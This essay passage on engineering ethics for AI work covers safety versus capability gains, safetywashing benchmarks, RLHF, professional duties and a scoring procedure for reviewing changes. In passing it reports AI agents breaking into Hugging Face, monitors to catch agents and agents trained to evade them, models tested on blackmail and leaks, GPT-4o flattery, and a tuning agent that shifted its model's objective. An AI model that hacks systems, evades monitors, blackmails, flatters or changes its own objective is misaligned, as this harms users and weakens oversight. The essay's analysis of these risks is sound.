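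Lazar was writing in April 2025, before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Whether a somewhat more capable group of agents could seriously damage other companies is now well within what researchers can foresee, since they can study the last attack and test the next model. How a superintelligence would treat people a century from now is much harder to foresee. An engineer can reasonably give more weight to the first question, but she should apply the same standard to predicted benefits. Lazar calls it heroic of Amodei to try to forecast what a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could achieve, and compares the task to predicting what would happen if a genie granted infinite wishes. Anyone who dismisses extinction as speculation therefore can't also justify faster training by pointing to a cure for nearly every disease.

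## Whether safety gains can be separated from performance gains

An engineer who can't tell whether faster AI progress is good overall may still be able to judge which advances should come first. Suppose AI agents that can take over other companies' computers are three years away, and a monitor that reliably catches them is four years away. People will then be exposed to these agents for a year without a reliable monitor. Finishing the monitor six months earlier halves that period, while finishing the agents six months earlier extends it to 18 months. An improvement that brings both forward by six months doesn't change it. If engineers can tell these kinds of work apart, some of them can do good without first settling whether faster progress is good overall.

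### The order in which technologies arrive

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) recommended slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. He called this differential technological development. He thought that completely banning a technology with large commercial potential was probably impossible, but that people could influence the order in which technologies appeared. In biology, for example, he wanted vaccines and sensors to come before new biological weapons.

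In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned the idea into a principle for governments and other funders. Their example is favoring low-emission technologies, which can replace more harmful ones. They think the approach may be particularly promising for AI and synthetic biology.

Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, objects that well-informed people often disagree about which technologies are protective. For example, many analysts thought that the seemingly defensive missile shield Ronald Reagan proposed would make an American first strike more likely, because the United States would have less to fear from retaliation. Bostrom himself, in his 2002 paper, counted superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, partly because it could help people build defenses against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that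 few people would classify it that way today, and wonders how much such judgments depend on which danger people are worried about at the time.

He finds it easier to classify existing technologies, such as flame-retardant building materials. The same is probably true in AI. Engineers can test whether a monitor catches today's agents, but not whether someone will later use it to train agents that evade monitors.

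### Capabilities externalities

In AI, the same model is often both protective and dangerous, so researchers need a way to compare how a single change affects safety and general capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) proposed one in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. They use the term "capabilities externality" for any general capability a model gains from work on a safety goal.

Suppose a model scores 60 on a safety test and 60 on a capability test. One method raises only the safety score to 70, while another raises both scores to 70. The second method has a capabilities externality. Since extra capability can make a model safer or more dangerous, it is less clear that the second method makes the model safer overall.

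Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to measure a method's effects on both safety and general capability and, for extra caution, to choose methods that leave general capability about the same. Sometimes this means aiming at a narrower goal. Truthfulness, for instance, combines accuracy, calibration (being as confident as one's record justifies) and honesty. Accuracy is a capability, so they suggest that safety researchers work on calibration and honesty.

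Their paper includes a worksheet of 15 questions, six of which concern the balance between safety and capability. The researcher first explains why the work improves safety more than capability, then describes a way in which it could speed up general capability or bring a catastrophe closer. Four checkboxes follow:

- The work advances tasks that capability researchers already study.
- It helps with general goals, a long list that includes efficiency, helpfulness and reasoning.
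- In people, the skill goes with general cognitive ability or education.
- The safety gain comes along with, or results from, a gain in capability.

The questionnaire has no total score, and no single answer is decisive. One completed example covers adversarial training, in which developers train an image classifier on pictures altered to fool it. The classifier becomes harder to fool, but it is also less accurate on ordinary pictures and more expensive to train. The method therefore does almost nothing to advance general AI capabilities, but these drawbacks are also why most companies don't use it.

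The worksheet's main weakness is that researchers judge their own work. Hendrycks and Mazeika completed it for at least two papers they had helped to write. Still, the worksheet requires researchers to write down the case against their own project, which others can check.

### Safety scores that follow capability

A safety score can also rise simply because a model has become more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, a study that Hendrycks also worked on, measured how often this happens. They took 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks, and adjusted the scores so that every benchmark had the same average and spread. They then gave each model a single capability score:

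capability of model i = Σ wⱼ zᵢⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the adjusted score of model i on benchmark j, and the weights wⱼ are chosen to spread the models out as much as possible. The resulting capability score captured about 71% of the variation in the 12 benchmark scores. The last step was to compare the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

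| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising stronger AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Calibration error | Being as confident as accuracy justifies | 0.20 |
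| Human jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreak prompts written by people | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68, so TruthfulQA correlated more closely with general capability than capability benchmarks did with one another. The same was true of about half of the safety benchmarks. Ren and colleagues warn that companies can use such benchmarks for "safetywashing", which means presenting a more capable model as a safer one.

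Whether calibration appears separable from performance can depend on the formula used to measure it. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also depends on accuracy, and the two had a correlation of 0.96. A lab could therefore report better calibration when its model had only learned more facts.

A high correlation with capability suggests that a property will improve anyway as models get stronger, so Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to work on something else. But the correlation does not show that every method of improving the property adds capability, or that stronger models are less dangerous. A weak model that misunderstands ethics can't do much harm, so the important thing is how safe a model is once it can do serious harm.

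The models in that study are now old, but newer tests also find that more capable models do not reliably behave more safely. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined AI agents are to use dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular measure of general ability.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, measured capability with two knowledge tests. Among 20 models from 2024 and 2025, the more knowledgeable ones tended to do better on simulated retail tasks (a correlation of 0.60). But in a nearly identical group of 21, they tended to be worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). This second correlation shrank to −0.16 when the team expanded the group to 40, though the samples are too small to show that the change is real. Models with similar knowledge scores also differed in safety by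 developer. This is consistent with developers' choices affecting safety, but the study can't establish the cause.

Mislabeled benchmarks remain a problem. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Scores on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior often correlated more strongly, whether positively or negatively, with capability than with other benchmarks for the same concept. In one widely used bias test, for example, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must answer who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons poorly, and accuracy on this test correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. Companies often report this test as their only bias result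 for a new model.

Refusal tests were an exception. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, so a developer needs to measure both rates.

### The cost of refusing mixed work

Work on reliability and honesty nearly always makes a product more valuable. Companies hesitate to deploy a model that confidently states falsehoods, so a more honest model will sell better even if it can't solve harder problems, and the revenue can pay for more compute. Defenders of the worksheet can reply that it counts only general capability, which researchers can measure, and that almost anything can draw money into AI, even a public warning about its dangers. This limit is sensible, but it means work with no capabilities externality can still speed up the field.

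Some safety researchers conclude that refusing all safety work that also improves capabilities would give up realistic safety methods in return for small delays. Suppose one project produces 1 unit of safety and no capability, while another takes the same effort and produces 10 units of safety and 1 of capability. If each unit of capability does as much harm as X units of safety do good, the second project has a net benefit of 10 − X, compared with 1 for the first. The second is therefore better whenever X is below 9, even though its ratio of safety to capability is worse.

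The size of X depends partly on how much safety research speeds up the field. One rough guess is that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored externalities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. At 1%, five years of progress would take about 18 fewer days. If a lost year of safety work adds 0.1 points of extinction risk, as assumed earlier, losing 18 days adds about 0.005 points. A tenth of the field should be able to reduce the risk by more than that. But the guess is about the average project, and a single very useful method could speed up progress much more.

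The forum post *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* argues that anyone who wants to advance capability for the sake of safety should have an overwhelming case for doing so. Investors, journals and the press reward capability advances, so people will find arguments for them more quickly than arguments against them. A single group can also go ahead without anyone else's agreement, so too many probably will.

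A critic who had worked on alignment at DeepMind replied in the comments that safety researchers often feel the opposite pressure, because their friends approve of safety work and they dislike the thought of contributing to a disaster. Each description is probably true of some people. The first description better fits the engineer in case B, who found a way to save 1% of pretraining compute. A frontier lab pays her to find such savings, so she should be suspicious of any safety argument for doing what she was going to do anyway.

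### Training on human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and those predictions serve as the reward for training the first model. Safety researchers helped develop the method to make models do what people want, but it also made chatbots much more useful. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider this gain a predictable externality, because users prefer smarter models, and training on their preferences may make a model more capable in general.

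Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that RLHF mattered little to companies' profits at the time, since imitating good examples worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed it anyway as it became more valuable. He also thought that avoiding it would create an overhang, in which people would underestimate AI for longer and progress would be more abrupt once they noticed what it could do.

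The forum post disputes both points. Before ChatGPT, few researchers worked at the frontier and they faced little commercial pressure, so an idea that looks obvious now might not have been developed for years. The post's example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. A small circle of users knew the trick for a few years before it became widely known, and labs then began training models to do it. The post argues that removing an overhang early just means reaching new capabilities sooner.

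The claim that a small early gain compounds into a much larger one is only partly right. Under steady exponential growth, the difference in capability keeps growing, but every later milestone arrives earlier by the same number of days. That number grows only if the gain also speeds up later research.

Nobody can test how AI would have developed without RLHF. Critics say the method made ChatGPT arrive sooner and set off a race among companies. Others blame the decision to release a free chatbot to everyone, since a lab could have used the same method for research without publicity. If the second group is right, much of the harm came from a business decision rather than the safety research.

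Safety gains are easier to separate from performance gains for particular rewards than for RLHF as a whole, and an engineer can test each reward separately. Rewarding agents for stopping when a task is broken may improve safety without adding capability, while the user ratings in case C may improve neither.

### A compute saving spent on safety tests

Suppose the lab in case B has 100 units of compute and uses 90 for pretraining and 2 for safety tests. The engineer's 1% saving on pretraining frees 0.9 units. If her managers give all of it to safety testing, the lab does 45% more testing and trains the same model as before, which looks like a pure gain for safety.

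But the lab can easily move compute from one use to another. If the managers were already going to increase testing to 2.9 units by cutting pretraining, the saving lets them do so without the cut, so the effect is a stronger model. Next year's training run will also need 1% less compute, and nobody has promised how the lab will use what it saves. To call her change safety work, the engineer would need good reason to believe that the extra tests would not have happened without it, and that the lab will keep using the savings for testing.

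In a similar case from one of the completed worksheets, researchers modified a popular software library to make GPT-2 generate text more efficiently, so that they could run safety experiments on text adventure games in a reasonable time. They admitted that this contributed to capabilities research, but left the box for general goals unchecked because other tools already offered similar speedups. That was reasonable for a small, old model. The excuse is weaker for the engineer in case B if her lab keeps the method secret because its rivals don't have it.

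An engineer can avoid most of this difficulty by making the tests use less compute. For example, Kadadekar's quick screen for quantized models saves compute on refusal tests. The lab might still spend the savings on training, but the screen doesn't make training itself more efficient.

### Where the distinction helps

The distinction between safety gains and performance gains is useful when an engineer can compare two versions of the same model and measure safety and capability separately. It can also help a safety team choose between two projects that would reduce the same danger by about the same amount, since the one that adds less capability is safer.

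Safety gains can't be separated from performance gains when the safety property is partly a capability. A medical assistant that gives fewer wrong doses has to know more medicine, and no one should withhold that improvement to keep the assistant less capable. The separation also fails when the work's main effects come through revenue or through what managers do with the compute. The engineer then has to estimate the size of both effects, even if the work is labeled "safety research."

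Much useful work also has no particular connection to safety. The cheaper scheduling model in case A is valuable because it helps hospitals and their patients, so its engineer does not need to present it as safety work.

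## What engineers owe and how to decide about a particular change

Engineers have duties to the people their work affects, whether or not the work counts as safety research. Professional codes describe many of these duties, but they leave open how much scrutiny a particular change needs before an engineer ships it.

### Duties in the professional codes

The code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, covers everyone who works in computing, including students. The ACM adopted the current version in June 2018 (ACM, 2018). The 1992 code required developers to make sure that a program would do what they said it would. They now also have to look for harmful side effects and possible misuse, as Scientific American's *Computer Programmers Get New Tech Ethics Code* explains.

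The duty to avoid harm covers unintended harm too. Engineers should think about everyone a decision could affect, and those responsible for an unintended harm must undo or reduce it as far as possible. Engineers should also analyze effects that appear only when the parts of a system work together. OpenAI attributed the flattery in its GPT-4o update to such an effect.

The ACM Code of Ethics calls for "extraordinary care" with machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its developers must reassess them frequently as the system evolves in use, "or it should not be deployed". Nobody can reliably predict the risks of a frontier model, so this rule permits routine tuning only if the developer keeps reassessing the risks.

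Engineers who see signs of danger have a duty to report them. If their leaders do nothing, it may be necessary to blow the whistle, but ACM warns that careless reports can also do harm. Trade secrets are confidential unless they are evidence that someone has broken the law, the organization's rules or ACM's code. Even then, an engineer should disclose them only to appropriate authorities. So the engineer in case B, who found a way to save 1% of pretraining compute at a frontier lab, must not publish her lab's methods as a protest. She could take evidence of a concealed safety failure to a regulator.

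An engineer's role and knowledge limit these duties. Engineers should work only in areas where they are competent and admit when they are not, so nobody expects a specialist in chip code to forecast human extinction. If she is worried about it, she should tell someone whose job is to assess that risk. Leaders have a heavier responsibility, especially when society comes to depend on their systems. If no standards of care exist for such a system, professionals must make sure somebody develops them. Each professional still has to decide whether to accept an assignment, and the ACM code makes her own ethical judgment the final guide.

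The ACM code does not settle the dispute about the pace of AI. Its central principle is that the public good comes first, and people on both sides believe they are serving it. ACM describes the code as a basis for judgment, not an algorithm. The code also predates ChatGPT, whereas the Institution of Civil Engineers overhauled its own code in April, partly because of the rise of AI (ICE 2026).

An ACM committee rules on complaints against members, but *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) points out that computing societies have no meaningful power to punish their members. Computing also lacks the common aim and the formal duty to a client that unite doctors.

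### Many hands

When a system does harm, it can be hard to tell who is to blame. In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum described this "problem of many hands" in computing. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, revisits it. Nobody in a company makes all the decisions about a product, and separate groups of engineers write its parts. The product also depends on other companies' software and on hardware that may fail. Machine learning involves even more people, because one group may choose the data, another may train the model, and a third may adapt it for a purpose the other two didn't have in mind.

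Suppose the cheaper scheduling model in case A leaves an operating room without a nurse. The cause could be the engineer's change, the original training data, or a setting that the hospital chose. Cooper and colleagues treat tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem. They also warn that developers can dismiss errors as inevitable. If a skin cancer detector is right 94% of the time, as promised, its makers can describe every missed cancer as one of the expected errors. But someone decided that 94% was good enough, and an engineer who lets accuracy fall to 93% to save money has also made a decision.

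In *Faultless responsibility*, Floridi (2016) proposes that when many individually harmless acts together cause harm, everyone who contributed should be fully responsible by default, whatever they intended. Kutz's account of complicity, by contrast, depends on intention. Floridi compares his proposal to how a neural network learns, where the error in the output passes back through the network so that every part can adjust. He aims more to prevent harm than to punish people. If people know in advance that they will all have to answer for the result, more of them will call for caution.

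Two Dutch court cases show how the default can change. Dutch law lets two cyclists ride side by side, but not three. In 1948 the Dutch Supreme Court held each of three cyclists fully responsible, because any of them could easily have corrected the violation. A similar rule let three boats moor side by side on a river, but not four. In 1931 the court held only the owner of the fourth boat responsible, because it was much harder for the other three to move.

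The engineer in case B can hold back her own change as easily as a cyclist can drop behind, but that would not prevent the harm, because the lab has thousands of other changes. The executives who decide when to train and release a model could do much more. If responsibility should depend on how easily a person can prevent the harm, as Floridi allows, the executives bear most of it.

Floridi accepts that his proposal can be unfair to people who meant no harm. It can also make cautious people withdraw while reckless ones carry on. If the most worried researchers leave a lab, for instance, the people who remain may be less careful. He also notes that a successful executive can challenge a boss more easily than a young employee can.

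Another objection is that blaming individuals lets companies and governments escape responsibility. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* argues that focusing on engineers' choices diverts scrutiny from business models and monopoly power, and that companies promote ethics partly to avoid regulation. Executives can keep engineers from understanding a project's full scope, and engineers who protest often resign or lose their jobs while the company carries on. *No One to Blame* (2026) adds that some people are formally responsible for a system but have no authority over it.

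These are good reasons not to make engineers the main target of blame, but engineers still have duties. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) sensibly argues that when a system causes harm, its developer is probably blameworthy to some extent, and so are the incentives and company culture that pushed the work forward. An engineer who reports a danger in writing also makes it harder for the company to escape blame, because its leaders can no longer say they didn't know.

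Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, suggests how to divide responsibility among the people involved. Someone decides what the system should optimize, others train it, a company deploys it, users give it instructions, and someone should watch for harm afterward. In Hilbert's view, a person is more responsible the more specifically they intended the kind of output that did the harm and the more easily they could have foreseen it. A developer of a language model is like someone who designs a die with an enormous number of sides and is responsible for the odds, even though she doesn't choose the result of any roll.

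On this account, the team in case C, which tunes an assistant on user ratings, is more responsible for any flattering answers users get than an engineer who only made those answers cheaper to produce. Hilbert admits that courts still need clearer rules for dividing liability among several companies. But courts can hold companies liable for design choices. The first such case to reach a jury concerned the design of Instagram and YouTube, and the jury found that Meta and Google had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud".

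Lawsuits usually come after the harm, which is too late if the harm is irreversible. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that companies therefore have to build accountability into a system before it acts, although a system that can only read data may need little of it.

### How the duties work in practice

In their papers, machine learning researchers have long valued performance above almost everything else. Abeba Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), describes a study of the values expressed in 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. The researchers labeled more than 3,500 sentences, and two people labeled 40% of the papers separately to check agreement. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) reports that in an early version of the study, performance was the most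 common value, appearing in 87% of the papers. The sample is now old, and it shows what researchers wrote, not how carefully they worked.

In 2020 one of the two conferences, NeurIPS, required every paper to discuss its possible effects on society. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine et al., 2021) analyzed all 1,898 statements. They averaged 169 words and tended to say more about benefits than harms. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, for example by writing "not applicable". The share was 24% for papers on optimization, but only 2% for papers on applications. So work that could affect many kinds of AI was the most likely to have no statement. This does not show that the researchers were careless, because NeurIPS had told them they could opt out if their work was very theoretical or general.

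Some researchers took writing broader impact statements seriously. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 had the longest statement, at 4,337 words. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) found researchers discussing bias, privacy, labor and the environment, and recommending ways to reduce harm.

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the required statement with a checklist. Its current guidance tells authors to mention any direct path to a harmful use, but it doesn't require someone who invents a generic algorithm for optimizing neural networks to point out that people could use it to make deepfakes faster. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026), a theoretical paper, for example, reports no known direct path to a specific impact beyond "the generic effects of progress in learning theory". That is a fair answer for one paper,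 but if thousands of authors leave out the generic effects of progress, nobody considers the combined effect of their work.

Product teams can fall short even when the effects are specific. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, November 2026) describes how an AI agent tuned the model that ranks search suggestions on a major Meta platform. The model handles more than a billion requests a day. The agent changed the model's code, trained the new version, and used the results to decide whether to keep the change. In 31 days it tested 1,097 changes and kept 325. Human engineers chose the objective, redirected the search when it got stuck, and reviewed the final model. In a test on real users, search volume rose by 0.23%, give or take 0.15 percentage points, but the suggestions took longer to appear. The campaign used about 360,000 processor-hours, or $720,000 at $2 an hour.

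On the NeurIPS checklist, Li and colleagues answered no to the question of whether their paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society. They admitted that they had not yet discussed risks such as a badly chosen reward, unsafe changes to the model, or worse results for some groups of users. They deserve credit for the admission, but the model had already reached real users by then. They also knew the risk of a badly chosen reward, because an earlier version of their agent had optimized a measure of clicks that turned out to be a poor predictor of what users did online. In the later campaign, some of the largest gains came from changing the weight given to different kinds of engagement in training. The agent was therefore changing the model's objective as well as how well the model met it.

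The team recorded every change, so it can trace each one to a particular training run. This solves much of the technical side of the many hands problem, but it leaves open who should have asked whether more searching was good for users.

Noticing a problem is often not enough to get it fixed. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, interviewed 14 people who design or oversee AI systems against human trafficking. Many had sincere ethical commitments, but their roles and institutions affected which concerns led to changes and which they narrowed or put off. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), several people said their seniority was why colleagues had listened to their concerns. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) found that ethics workers at technology companies had to rely on personal influence, often at high risk to themselves. All three studies rely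 on interviews or similar methods, so they can't show how often concerns get lost. But they suggest that a reviewer without the power to delay a launch will not achieve much.

### How much scrutiny a change needs

The procedure below combines these duties and findings. Nobody has tested it, and the numbers are a starting point for judgment. An engineer gives a change 0, 1 or 2 points for each of four features.

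| Feature | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to frontier capability (F) | No frontier lab would use it | A frontier lab might adopt it | It improves a frontier lab's training or research |
| Effect on behavior (B) | Same outputs at lower cost | Outputs may change, for example after rounding weights | It changes what training rewards or what the system may do |
| Spread (S) | One team or customer | Many customers, or one lab's future models | Millions of users, or anyone who downloads it |
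| Difficulty of reversal (R) | The team can undo it and its effects within a day | Undoing it takes longer or leaves some effects behind | Nobody can undo it |

The score is

(F + B) × (S + R)

The first sum roughly measures what could go wrong, and the second measures how hard it would be to contain. Multiplying them gives a score of 0 to any change with no effect on the frontier or on behavior, however widely it spreads. Otherwise almost every piece of free software would need a special review.

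**Ordinary testing (0 to 2 points).** The engineer compares the quality of the old and new versions, and also their refusals if the model can refuse requests. A colleague reviews the change, and the team keeps the old version in case it needs to restore it.

**A written assessment (3 or 4 points).** The engineer writes about a page on who could be worse off, which test would show it, and who could reverse the change. A colleague who gains nothing from the launch reads the assessment. The organization also tests all the changes in a new model together, since changes that each look safe can be harmful in combination.

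**Changes that score 6 points or more get a review from outside the team.** The reviewers don't report to the team's manager. They see the raw results and any objections from testers, and they can delay the launch. Someone also monitors the system after release. For the most capable models, some reviewers should come from outside the company.

A narrow system can be dangerous even with a low score. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) suggests that AI agents that break into computer systems should have levels of oversight like those in biology laboratories, with a review board to consider the most dangerous tools before publication. A change that could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid should therefore go to outside review whatever its score.

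A delay needs a better reason than general unease. Roughly, it is worthwhile if

p × c × H > b × t

where p is the probability of a serious fault, c is the chance that the test finds it, H is the harm the fault would do before anyone corrected it, b is the benefit lost per day of waiting, and t is the length of the delay in days. A small p can still justify waiting if H is very large, as it may be when nobody can reverse the change.

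An engineer is justified in refusing to work on a change if she knows it will deceive or seriously injure people, or if managers want to ship it despite a failed safety test. She can also be justified in refusing if the change could realistically cause grave and irreversible harm and nobody will let her investigate it. She should normally object inside the organization first, unless that would leave people in immediate danger.

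### The four cases

All the figures below that describe hospitals, users and budgets are invented.

Suppose the engineer in case A made the model 30% cheaper by rounding its weights. The change scores 0 for the frontier, 1 for behavior and 1 for spread. It also scores 1 for reversal, because the firm can restore the old model but can't undo a missed operation. The total is 2, so the change needs ordinary testing.

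Suppose the lower price brings in 40 new hospitals, and the model prevents two canceled operations a week in each. Delaying the release by two days for a test would then result in about 23 cancellations. If there is a 5% chance of a fault that would cause five extra cancellations in each of the firm's 240 hospitals before anyone noticed, the expected harm is 60 cancellations. A test that finds 80% of such faults would prevent an expected 48 cancellations, so it is worth doing. Another 12 days of review would result in about 137 more cancellations and could prevent at most the remaining 12. The firm should run the two-day test and, if the model passes, ship it.

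In case B, the change scores 2 for the frontier and 0 for behavior. If the lab keeps the method secret, spread and reversal score 1 each. The overall score is then 4, so the engineer should write an assessment. Publishing the method would raise spread and reversal to 2 each and the overall score to 8. If the method stays secret but her managers use the saving to train a stronger model, behavior may change too. That would raise the overall score from 4 to 6, and outside reviewers should then examine the finished model.

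The cost of waiting depends on when the review happens. Suppose the training run costs $300 million and lasts 100 days, and the change saves $30,000 a day. A two-week review during the run then costs $420,000. A review that finishes before the run starts costs almost nothing. If, as assumed earlier, a colleague would find the same change three weeks later, a two-week wait delays the frontier by at most 50 minutes.

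People disagree about whether slower progress saves lives or leads to more deaths, so those 50 minutes are no help in deciding whether a review is worthwhile. A better reason for a review is that it lets people ask what the lab will do with the saving and whether safety tests will keep up.

The engineer should therefore submit her change with the assessment and ask those questions. If she thinks the lab is behaving recklessly, she should refuse openly. Hiding the result would be dishonest and would prevent the lab's leaders from responding to her objection.

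In case C, the change scores 0 for the frontier and 2 for behavior, since it alters what training rewards. If the assistant has millions of users, the change scores 2 for spread. It scores 1 for reversal because the team can withdraw the update but can't undo the effects of bad advice people have already followed. The total is 6, so the change needs review from outside the team.

Suppose the assistant answers 10 million factual questions a week, and the update would improve 50,000 of the answers. Delaying it a day for an accuracy test would leave about 7,000 answers unimproved. Suppose there is also a 20% chance that the update makes the assistant endorse users' mistakes in another 200,000 answers a week, and that the team would take a week to notice. The expected harm is then 40,000 bad answers. A test that catches the problem 90% of the time would prevent an expected 36,000 of them, which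 clearly justifies waiting a day.

Users would miss 50,000 better answers during a full week of review, so the review is worthwhile only if a bad answer does at least 1.4 times as much harm as a better answer does good. But the team in case C has no separate measure of accuracy and might not notice a drop in accuracy for eight weeks. If so, the review would prevent 288,000 bad answers and easily be worth the delay. The team should run the accuracy test immediately and hold the update until the outside reviewers have seen the results.

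Testing will still miss rare failures. If one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, the assistant gives 1,000 dangerous answers a week, but a test of 1,000 questions has only about a 10% chance of finding one. The team would need about 30,000 questions for a 95% chance. As a real example of this scale, Hilbert cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.01% of messages to ChatGPT show signs of psychosis or mania, which comes to about 2 million a week. A team with that many users has to keep checking for rare failures after release.

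In case D, the volunteer's code scores 2 for spread and 2 for reversal, because anyone can copy it and nobody can recall it. If it performs exactly the same calculations faster and frontier labs already have something better, it scores 0 for the frontier and 0 for behavior. The total is then 0, and the volunteer can release it after ordinary testing. If the code also rounds the weights, the total rises to 4, or to 8 if it is good enough for a frontier lab to adopt.

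The volunteer could release the exact version now and hold the rounded version until someone has compared the two versions' refusals. Suppose 1,000 students and clinics would each save $200 a month with the rounded version. A week's delay would cost them about $46,000 in total. If a review has a 1% chance of finding a good reason not to release it, the review is worthwhile only if it would then prevent at least $4.6 million of harm. Harm that large is unlikely from a small chatbot but plausible from an agent that can break into company networks. Happe and colleagues conclude that developers should withhold a tool if it makes malicious use much easier without helping defenders nearly as much. Software for running thousands of hacking agents at once would meet that condition, though general serving code rarely does.

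### Where different ways of reasoning agree

People with very different ethical views could accept most of these decisions. The table compares someone who maximizes expected value, someone who prioritizes avoiding catastrophe, and someone guided mainly by the duties of the job.

| Case | Expected value | Precaution | Role duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ship after the two-day test | Same, since no global catastrophe is realistic | Same, and tell hospitals about known limits |
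| B | Depends on whether faster progress is good | No clear answer for one engineer, but favors an agreement among labs | Hand it in with a written assessment |
| C | Test before launch | Test before launch | Test before launch and don't knowingly mislead users |
| D | Release unless likely misuse outweighs the benefits | Hold back if it could realistically contribute to a catastrophe | Release with honest documentation |

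They disagree most about case B. A person who maximizes expected value might want to hide the change if convinced that faster progress is dangerous, or hide a failed safety test if convinced of the opposite. Someone guided by role duties would reject both, because other people at the lab need honest information to do their own jobs. Following the role protects against individual misjudgment, but it assumes that somebody above the engineer is making responsible decisions, and the case for it weakens as that becomes less true.

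They could also disagree about case C once the tests are finished. Suppose the update produces 60,000 better answers and 10,000 new flattering mistakes a week. Someone who counts only expected value could ship it if each mistake does less than six times as much harm as a better answer does good. A person guided by professional duty would object to knowingly misleading some users for the benefit of others, and would want to fix the flattery or warn users before shipping. The precautionary reasoner would have no special objection, since the mistakes are not catastrophic and the team can withdraw the update.

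In case D, expected-value and precautionary reasoners differ when nobody has a reliable probability of disaster. The first uses her best guess, while the second may hold back code for a dangerous model until someone has tested it. The volunteer's professional duties favor sharing, since the ACM praises contributions to free software, but also include considering misuse.

### Weak points of the procedure

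The scores look more precise than they are. Reasonable engineers could disagree about whether a frontier lab might adopt a method, and in case D that one point can move the change from ordinary testing to a written assessment. The scores also don't measure the size of the gain or the severity of the possible harm. A 1% saving and a 50% saving get the same total, and a scheduling error can score the same as a wrong drug dose, which is much more likely to kill someone. Organizations should raise the level of review when the gain or the possible harm is unusually large.

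Engineers who score their own work have a reason to choose low numbers. Hendrycks and Mazeika's safety worksheet also lets researchers assess their own work. Experience with NeurIPS impact statements suggests that many people would write only a few general sentences. Random checks by someone outside the team would help, but only if that person can send a change back.

Review also takes time. If a lab makes 10,000 changes a year and spends an hour assessing each, it needs five or six full-time reviewers. Assessing changes in batches takes less time but makes it harder to find out which one caused a problem. AI agents make review harder still because they can produce changes faster than anyone can read about them. The people who start such an agent should at least review its objective beforehand and the combined result of its changes afterward.

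The procedure can delay safety improvements too. Removing a reward that causes flattery changes the model's behavior, so it gets the same 2 points as adding one. A team that finds a serious fault should be free to restore the previous version immediately and complete the assessment later.

Finally, a company can follow every step and still take part in a dangerous race, because its reviewers have no control over its rivals. The volunteer in case D, by contrast, has no employer to appoint a reviewer. Another maintainer could check the code, but perhaps neither of them knows what harm people could do with the fastest models.
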